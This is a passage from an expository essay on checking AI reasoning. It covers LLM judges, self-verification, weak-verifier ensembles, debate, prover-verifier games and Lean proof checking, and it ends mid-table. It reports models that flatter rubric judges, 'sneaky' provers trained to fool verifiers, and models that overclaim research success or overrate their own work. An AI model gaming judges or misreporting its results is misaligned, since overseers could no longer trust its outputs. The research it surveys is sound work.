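A judge's mistakes matter more when it checks steps than when it checks criteria, because a solution is sound only if every step is. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will find a fault in more than half of sound 40-step solutions. Repeating each judgement and taking a vote removes random slips but not consistent mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which links criteria to particular steps, found that a judge's repeated verdicts on the same solution agreed 98.3% of the time. This suggests that random slips were rare, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

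### Who chooses the pieces

Splitting the check makes each judgement smaller and shows which one failed, so a person or a second model can recheck it. The verifier still has to work out whether 34 is the right count, or whether an answer makes the claim that a criterion requires. Someone also has to choose the steps or criteria before the verifier can start.

The solver usually decides where a step ends when it starts a new line. If it writes "By counting, the total is 47" as a single step, judging that step means solving the whole problem. Agrawal and colleagues list poor division into steps as a limitation of their method because it makes it less clear which part of a solution deserves credit. Whoever writes a rubric has to know in advance what a good answer contains and how a bad one might go wrong. A model trained against the rubric can also exploit the judge in ways the writer didn't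 foresee, such as the flattery and self-praise listed in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some of the criteria at every training step, so that the policy can't rely on a template that fits the full list. This makes the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it can't penalise a fault that nobody listed.

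## Can a model check itself, or a weaker model check a stronger one?

Most of the judges in the previous section were separate from the models they judged, and the strongest were the most reliable. But the strongest model available has no stronger model to check it. The obvious substitutes are the model itself and weaker models. Either can help only if telling right answers from wrong ones takes less skill, or a different skill, than producing right answers.

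### What a model gains from checking

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy that a generator *f* gains when a verifier *g* filters its answers:

gap(*f*, *g*) = accuracy of the answers from *f* that *g* accepts − accuracy of all the answers from *f*.

If *f* and *g* are the same model, the gap measures what the model gains by checking itself. For a single problem, suppose the generator is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *u* of wrong ones. Then

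gap = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*u*) − *p*.

A hypothetical model gets the divisibility problem right half the time. When it checks its own answers, it accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 45 right and 20 wrong, so accuracy rises from 50% to 69% among the accepted answers, a gap of 19 points. On an easier problem that it gets right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates give 81 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 95%, a gap of 5 points, but the most it could have risen was 10. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the largest possible gain. It is 38% for the first problem and 53% for the second. If the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, both gaps are zero, however good it is at solving problems.

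Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH from models that had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Almost no method of checking their own answers helped the smallest models, even though they could solve some of the problems. Medium-sized and large models always gained when they wrote out a justification before giving a score. With one such method, the relative gain rose steadily with the computation used to train the model, but the absolute gain showed no similar trend.

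When one model checked another, the gap was larger with stronger verifiers and smaller with stronger generators. Song and colleagues also trained models on the answers those models had accepted, then repeated the process. The gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at least as quickly for large models as for small ones, and the models' answers became less varied.

### The early failures of self-correction

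Evidence from 2023 and 2024 was discouraging for the many researchers who had hoped that a model could fix its answer by rereading it. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* found that models were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing an answer. A 2024 review by Kamoi and colleagues, which Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) cite in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, found no reliable demonstration that a model could correct itself on general tasks through prompting and its own feedback alone.

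In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) traced the hope that models can check their own answers to the complexity-theory argument that checking is easier than solving. They thought this argument was irrelevant to language models to the extent that they do "approximate retrieval". A program that checks a plan needs less computation than one that finds it, but a model that recalls a plausible verdict isn't running either program.

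On formal reasoning and planning problems, models that criticised their own answers often did worse than models that answered once. This can happen when a model spoils more right answers than it corrects wrong ones. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time, and on review it replaces a fifth of its right answers with wrong ones and corrects a tenth of its wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 52%.

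Stechly and colleagues got much better results with an external checker that was sound, meaning that it never accepted a wrong answer, even when it gave no elaborate criticism. With such a checker, a model that is right only one time in ten can keep trying until an answer passes. Its chance of success within 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Mainly for this reason, Kambhampati argues that language models should propose answers and a sound program should check them, though this is possible only where someone can write the program.

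These findings come from prompting the models of the time. Training can do better, as Chen and colleagues found when they rewarded models for judging their own answers correctly. Self-trained verification also improved on prompting, using a different approach.

Without such training, how much a model's review of its own answer helps varies by task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measured how well such a review separates right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's review scored 0.886, while the probability it had originally given the answer scored 0.753. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the original probability scored 0.742 and the review did considerably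 worse. Perhaps the misconceptions that lead a model to a wrong answer also affect its review.

### Finding the right answer among eight

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain) compares how often a model's eight sampled answers to a problem include a right one with how often the model then picks a right one from them. The test used 86 AIME problems, whose whole-number answers are easy to mark without error. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer for 47 problems (54.7%) but picked a right answer for only 36 (41.9%), so it discarded a right answer on 11 problems.

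Jain reports that self-selection still captured 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. The corresponding figure for Gemini-3.5-flash was 43%. The stronger of the two models lost more right answers, and Jain concludes that the problem gets worse as models become more capable, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

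Jain also had outside models make the selection. Compared with self-selection, a stronger model from another company raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. The test had only 86 problems, so these are differences of three problems and two. Both are in the direction we would expect, but the test is too small to show how large the effects are.

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) deals with cases where all the samples are wrong. Its method uses the verifier's findings to write new candidates, then selects again. This beat selection from the original candidates in 9 of 16 settings, tied in 4 and did worse in 3. When all five original programs for a coding problem were wrong, the method found a correct one in 15.4% of cases with a Gemma model and 3.3% with a Qwen model.

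### Which answers are hard to check

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how problem difficulty, generator strength and verifier strength affect checking. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. Fifteen models, mostly open with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each answered every problem 64 times and then checked samples of one another's answers. Where possible, each sample had four right answers and four wrong ones, so a verifier couldn't do well just by guessing how hard the problem was.

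Verifiers accepted more of the right answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but difficulty had no predictable effect on how many wrong answers they rejected. The strength of the generator mainly affected how well verifiers caught wrong answers, and they missed many more of the errors that strong models made. Verifiers probably reject right answers when their own attempt at the problem goes wrong, and probably miss strong models' errors because those models seldom make obvious mistakes that can be caught in a quick reading.

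Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them. On problems of medium difficulty, checking improved in line with solving. Being better at solving made little difference on easy problems, or on hard ones until the verifier passed a threshold.

Paying for a larger generator or a stronger verifier isn't always worthwhile. When the same verifier filtered both models' answers, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.5%. When the generator was strong and the problems were very easy or very hard, neither GPT-4o nor a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model helped much as a verifier, so GPT-4o had little advantage.

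### Why models miss their own mistakes

A good verifier for other models' answers may be a poor one for its own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. They had models check their own answers, answers from models in the same family (such as a larger Qwen3 checking a smaller one), and answers from other families. They measured

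verifier gain = precision of the verifier − accuracy of the solver.

Verifier gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer, but the estimate can be too high. Suppose a solver is nearly always right on easy problems and nearly always wrong on hard ones, and a verifier accepts every answer to the easy problems and none to the hard ones. The verifier's precision would be high, but resampling would barely improve accuracy. Still, when Lu and colleagues had 12 models check one another's answers with up to ten attempts per problem, verifier gain predicted the actual improvements well.

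Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from having a model from another family check them. A verifier helped less when it tended to give answers similar to the solver's. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. As a result, they gained no more from self-checking than weaker solvers did.

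This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who found that larger models gained more. But they tested older models without reasoning training, and Lu and colleagues also found larger self-checking gains among older models. Lu and colleagues suspect that newer models already check themselves while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Checking while solving would leave fewer mistakes for a later self-check to find.

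Accuracy alone doesn't always show whether a verifier is useful. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether medical statements followed from given evidence, using 80 items. They conclude that models recognise invalid reasoning more reliably than they produce valid reasoning. However, in all 32 combinations they report, the verifier's accuracy is identical to the solver's initial accuracy, which is the score a verifier would get by approving every answer.

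Models can also favour their own work when there is no single right answer. An early study, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, had models rate summaries from one to five and compared the scores they gave their own summaries with the scores they gave other summaries. GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability doesn't reduce self-preference and can increase it.

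A model's high rating of its own work is a mistake only if the work doesn't deserve it, so testing for this bias requires an independent standard. Epoch AI has one for its own tasks, which include designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test of six models on 11 such tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch tested six models, including the two in the title, none met the standard it expects of its employees, so a model that judged its own work to be up to that standard would have been mistaken.

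*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests that models overrate their own research. Models tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

### Letting the answers vote

A majority vote needs no judge, and it works when the right answer is common and wrong answers are scattered, as with Montgomery and colleagues' solver. It didn't fix the selection problem in Jain's experiment, where the samples often disagreed. If the most common answer is wrong, sampling more answers makes the vote more likely to choose it.

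A developer can also use the vote as a reward in training, with no reference answers. The program samples several answers to a problem, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the samples that agree with it. On problems where the majority is right, this makes the model more consistent, so a single answer becomes about as reliable as a vote. For Montgomery and colleagues' solver on AIME 2024, the gain would be up to 16 points, or more if training on some problems helps with others.

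But the same reward strengthens common mistakes. Suppose a policy answers the divisibility problem with 53 three times, 47 twice and 48 once. The three wrong answers of 53 each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1. The two right answers of 47 get an advantage of −1, so training makes the right answer less likely. Once every sampled answer is 53, the advantages are all zero and training can't correct the mistake.

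A policy could even earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem. A short run on a small set of problems may end before the policy learns to do this, but longer training gives it more time to. Because the reward measures agreement, it would keep rising while accuracy collapsed. A developer could notice this only by comparing some answers with a source other than the vote.

### Combining weak verifiers

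A large group of mediocre verifiers can also substitute for one good one. *Weaver*, by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, combined more than 30 verifiers, some of them trained scorers and others general models acting as judges. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the individual verifiers were right between 43% and 62% of the time. Their combined verdict was right 91% of the time when at least 20 of them agreed, but only 48% of the time when they were evenly split.

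Weaver turns each verifier's score into a yes or no, drops the verifiers that say yes or no too often, and gives more weight to those it estimates to be reliable. It can make that estimate without knowing which answers are right. Suppose three verifiers make independent errors and are equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Let *m*₁₂ be how often the first two agree minus how often they disagree, and let *c* be how often a verifier is right minus how often it is wrong. Then *m*₁₂ = *c*₁*c*₂, and likewise for the other pairs, so

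*c*₁² = *m*₁₂*m*₁₃ / *m*₂₃.

If the first and second verifiers agree on 62% of answers, the first and third on 56%, and the second and third on 54%, then the values of *m* are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. This gives *c*₁ = 0.6, so the first verifier is right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for the second and 60% for the third.

With 100 samples per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver reached 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 45.5% for a majority vote and 42.9% for a single answer. Its average over all the benchmarks was 87.7%, one point above OpenAI's o3-mini. A small model trained to imitate the group's scores kept up to 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy. Weaver still needs reference answers for 1% of the data, which it uses to decide what score counts as a yes.

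Saad-Falcon and colleagues define the "generation-verification gap" differently from Song and colleagues, as the share of questions with at least one right answer among 100 samples minus the accuracy of a majority vote. On GPQA Diamond, this gap is 37.3 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 64.5 for one with 8 billion. The smaller model's wider gap doesn't mean that it knows more than it can select, because the questions are multiple choice and a model that guesses will usually hit the right option somewhere in 100 attempts. The smaller model gave at least one right answer on 95.2% of questions and the larger one on 82.8%.

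### When verifiers share mistakes

Both Weaver and the calculation of reliability from agreement assume that the verifiers err independently, given whether the answer is right. Suppose the second and third verifiers in the example share many of their errors, perhaps because they learned from similar data, and so agree on 75% of answers instead of 54%, with nothing else changed. The formula then estimates the second verifier's accuracy at 100%, the third's at 75%, and the first's at only 62%, though the first is really the best. Weaver's results suggest that its collection of verifiers was varied enough to avoid a failure this severe, but agreement alone can't show whether a new collection is varied enough.

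Shared errors also limit what any number of judges can achieve. If the errors of *n* equally good judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Gupta and Joshi's report that nine leading judges are worth about two independent votes corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3. Replacing one of the nine with a judge that makes different mistakes would help more than adding many that make the same ones. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that verification works best across families.

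### Training a strong model to be checkable

The methods so far leave the solver's answers as they are. A developer can instead train a strong model to write answers that a weak one can check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes an experiment on grade-school mathematics with two models related to GPT-4. The stronger one, the prover, had used about a thousand times as much computation in its initial training as the weaker one, the verifier. Training alternated between two phases:

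1. The verifier learns to predict whether the prover's solutions are correct.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it gets a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the "sneaky" role, it gets a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

In each round, the verifier trained on the sneaky solutions from the previous round, so tricks that had worked before stopped working. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then multiplied 9 by 5 to get 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and made no calculation errors after that. Training ended when the sneaky prover could no longer fool the verifier.

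The helpful solutions were also easier for people to check. Training only for correct answers made solutions harder to check, and people working under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. However, the helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correct answers. The method shifts some of the work of checking from the reader to the writer, but it still needs reference answers, because both phases depend on knowing which solutions are correct.

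### Giving a weak judge a critic

Debate is meant to help a weak judge without training any of the models. Usually, two strong models argue before a weaker one. Christiano, in the earlier dispute over whether checking is easier than producing, hoped that a second AI system could find flaws that a weaker judge could then confirm. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested something close to this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer answers a question and defends its answer, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only the proposer.

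The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see the problem and the proposed answer. Its score was the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. The last two columns of the table show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked something out instead of only summarising what it was given.

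| Debaters and judge | Change in score from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

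The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain in the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. A second defender of the answer didn't help in the two code pairings where Elasky and colleagues tried it, so the critic's benefit didn't come from extra computation alone.

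They identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The strong model was better at checking than at solving in all five pairings, so that wasn't enough for debate to help.

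Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, but it still benefited from a critic. A critic can point to a square in the puzzle that breaks the proposed rule, or give an input on which a program fails. The judge then only has to check that one case, which takes far less skill than finding the rule or writing the program. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in at least 94% of cases with or without the arguments that followed the critic's opening statement.

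In those pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. Using the critic's verdict without a judge would have worked about as well. Checking matters more if the critic may be deceptive, but the critics here only gave their own verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a deceptive critic would mislead a weak judge.

### Checks that work against a dishonest prover

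An interactive proof is designed for that case. In complexity theory, the term describes an exchange in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before accepting or rejecting it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc adapt the idea to a person reviewing a language model's claim, and allow for the person making mistakes. Each check has two numbers. The first, *q*, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when the reviewer does the check correctly, whatever the model says. The second, *c*, is the least chance that the reviewer does the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes the check as actually performed is then at most

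*q*′ = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The reviewer rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of the *q*′ values for the passed checks falls to a chosen limit δ or below. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers based on earlier questions.

In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists the requirements, picks one at random and compares the model's answer with the original records. If only one of 20 requirements fails, a random check finds it with probability 1/20. Even an organiser who never makes a mistake would need 59 passed checks to bring δ down to 5%, almost three times the 20 needed to check the whole list once.

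Random checks save work only when each is likely to expose a false claim. Freivalds' test for a matrix product meets this condition. To check that *AB* = *C*, the verifier picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If the product is wrong, the two sides differ at least half the time. For matrices with 100 rows and columns, one test takes 30,000 multiplications, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes a million.

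Suppose a reviewer does each test correctly 95% of the time. After five tests, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 0.525⁵, or 4%. But the reviewer could also make a mistake in any of the five tests of a correct product, so the chance of accepting it could be as low as 0.95⁵, or 77%. A sixth test would lower these bounds to 2% for a wrong product and 74% for a correct one. Splitting a check into small pieces therefore helps only if each piece is easy enough to do reliably. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each human judge saw one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

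They also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult science and general questions. Answers that passed without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. Questions like these have no equivalent of Freivalds' test. A reviewer can ask for more detail and check it, but passing that check is evidence only if someone has already worked out how likely a false claim is to fail.

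## Can proof checkers and program tests take over the reasoning?

A reviewer who makes random checks can only reduce the chance that a false claim gets through. A proof assistant, which includes a proof checker, is designed to stop every false claim by checking every step of a formal proof. Program tests are a much weaker check because they try only a few inputs.

### How Lean checks a proof

Users of Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, first write a formal statement, which is code that defines the claim. The proof is a separate object that records every step. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks whether that object proves the statement.

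In Lean, the claim that 3 divides 15 means that there is a whole number *c* for which 15 = 3 × *c*. The proof object contains the number 5 and a proof that 15 = 3 × 5, which the kernel confirms by computing both sides. Longer proofs combine such pieces. If one object proves *P* and another proves that *P* implies *Q*, putting them together proves *Q*, and the kernel only has to confirm that *P* is the same statement in both. The kernel doesn't have to find the number 5 or a useful implication.

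People and AI systems usually write short instructions, such as one to simplify both sides of an equation, and other parts of Lean turn these into a proof object. A mistake in those parts does no harm as long as the kernel rejects the faulty object. Fluent writing can sway a trained verifier, but it doesn't affect the kernel, which has no rules about style.

The prover, whether human or AI, does the hard work of writing the proof. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. Formal proofs are easier to write now because they can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems, and because AI can write them. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13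 million lines of Lean, in 11 days.

### Errors in the kernel

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about number sequences, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. The false proof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independently written kernel. Nanoda did check that part, but it had a different bug, and the proof exploited both bugs.

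Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took this as evidence against storing huge proof objects so that other programs can recheck them. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with a cybersecurity AI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This shows that a second kernel can reject false proofs that the first one accepts, but not how often it would catch an ordinary mistake, since these mistakes came from a deliberate search for bugs.

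Lean's developers have since gone further by proving that a kernel is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes in its checking procedure. The proof assumes that set theory itself is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler and other software needed to run the kernel. To guard against errors in that software, the developers also made con-ron, a version in the programming language Rust that relies on different software.

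### True of the formal statement, wrong for the question

A perfect kernel can still accept a wrong answer if the formal statement doesn't match the question. Here are two ways to state an answer to the divisibility problem in Lean:

```
((Finset.Icc 1 100).filter (fun n => 3 ∣ n ∨ 5 ∣ n)).card = 47

((Finset.range 101).filter (fun n => 3 ∣ n ∨ 5 ∣ n)).card = 48
```

Both statements count the numbers in a set that are divisible by 3 or 5. The set in the first line runs from 1 to 100. The other set, `Finset.range 101`, runs from 0 to 100, so its count includes 0, which is divisible by both 3 and 5. Both statements are true, and the kernel will accept a proof of either, but only the first answers the question, which was about positive integers.

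Zero causes the same trouble in an example from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive integers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

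Mistakes like these are common in the benchmarks that developers use to test AI provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The table shows some of the faults it describes.

| Fault | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A theorem about finite-dimensional spaces doesn't say that the space is finite-dimensional | The statement is false, so no one can prove it |
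| Missing part | The problem asks for an inequality and for when the two sides are equal, but the statement contains only the inequality | The problem becomes easier |
| Unfamiliar arithmetic | Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives 0 | The statement changes meaning |
| Contradictory conditions | No object meets all the conditions | The statement is true for no interesting reason |

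Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings. Many warnings are harmless, but a machine could confirm a fault for 398 of them. Half of those came from one benchmark whose files declared claims true without proof, and a prover could simply cite those claims. The counts aren't error rates, because the 13 versions share many problems.

Such faults can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 faulty problems that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers solved none of them at first, but after corrections one solved three and the other solved two. When a statement is weaker than the original problem, the score is too high. For example, an AI system called Aristotle solved the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 124 by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the faulty translation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

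Repeated failure to prove a formal statement may be a sign that the statement is false. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to formalise part of statistics, in which three false statements survived several rounds of review by AI. The AI kept reporting that a proof was incomplete and proposing bigger changes to it, until a person found counterexamples to the statements. The paper recommends rechecking a statement when attempts to prove it keep failing. This wouldn't help with the statement about 48, which is easy to prove.

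Models can help compare a formal statement with the original, but they can't yet replace a person. On 92 problems chosen to test this, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but only 24% of the faults it reported were real. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) tested newer models on 98 items from three projects that turn mathematical papers into Lean. Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes rated partial translations as more complete than they were, while GPT-6 Sol sometimes rated faithful ones as partial. The study recommends that a person confirm any match before relying on it.

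### Rewarding answers that Lean can prove

A developer who wants to use Lean for training can't have a person check every translation. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model being trained answers each problem eight times. An automatic system takes only the most common answer, translates it and the problem into Lean, checks that the translation seems consistent with the original, and looks for a proof. If it finds one, the responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

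If the proof attempt fails, the answer may be wrong, or it may be right and the system failed to find a proof. Chen and colleagues then slightly penalise the most common answer and compare the others by how often they occur. In the earlier example, three responses gave 53, two gave 47 and one gave 48, so a majority vote rewarded 53. When the proof of 53 fails, their formula gives about +0.086 to each 47, −0.164 to 48 and −0.003 to each 53. This favours the right answer, 47, but only because it is more common than 48.

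The kernel should never accept a false formal statement, but the system as a whole accepts some wrong answers. On the training problems, its precision was 84.5%, so about 15 of every 100 answers it accepted were wrong. Its recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, was 88.0%. A language model acting as judge had a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute their system's errors to the steps before the kernel, such as the translation. If the translation counted from zero and 48 were the most common answer, the system would prove 48 and reward it.

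The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after training three models with different rewards.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with reference answer | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Language model as judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, or the majority vote if the proof fails | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

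JURY-RL did about as well as training with reference answers, without using any. But the fourth row raises doubt about how precise these scores are. As described, that method rewards the most common answer whether or not the proof succeeds, which is the same as a majority vote. Yet it scores 4 and 7 points lower than majority voting for the two Qwen models. Either the two methods differed in some undescribed way, or results vary so much between training runs that the smaller differences in the table mean little.

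### How people and machines checked the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. It had been open since 1859 and has many consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no version for human readers, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

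One day later, the Lean and Mathlib maintainers certified the proof in their communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They answered four questions that Buzzard had posted the week before.

| Question | Work by machines | Work by people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | None reported | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Computers compiled the whole library | Dozens of people ran this and got the same exported proof |
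| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement | Volunteers wrote a file containing only the statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, checked the exported proof | Programmers had written independent kernels |

People had written the formal statement before there was a proof to check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding it to Mathlib along with the theory it depends on. This matters because a prover who also writes the statement could, by accident or on purpose, choose one that is easier to prove. The comparison tools would also have exposed any changed definition in the 17 million lines.

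The mechanical checking was fast. Con-leche checked the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). Nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he separately confirmed that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

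The proof is correct, but people have only begun to follow the argument. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems. As of November 22, the guide reduced the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other claims but did not fully prove any of them, relying on the Lean code for the missing parts.

Torres describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo wrote in ordinary mathematical prose. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it in November 2026, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. Someone has to judge whether each reported problem is real, whereas a kernel's rejection of a formal proof needs no such judgement.

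Some papers come with Lean code that checks only part of the result. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of these didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

A formal proof can also establish a theorem without showing that the written proof is sound. An AI translating a flawed argument may repair or replace the faulty part to get something that Lean accepts. For example, *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, but a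 reader can't rely on every step of the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs halt. So no procedure can faithfully translate every possible text, though experts can still agree on what a particular statement means, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Tests check only some of the inputs

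Most programs come with tests rather than proofs. A specification is a description of what a program should do, and a set of tests is a partial one, because it covers only the inputs someone chose. Suppose we ask a model for a program that counts the multiples of 3 or 5 from 1 up to any number *n*, and we test it with these values:

| *n* | Right answer | Program that forgets the overlap |
|---|---|---|
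| 5 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 14 | 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 15 | 7 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

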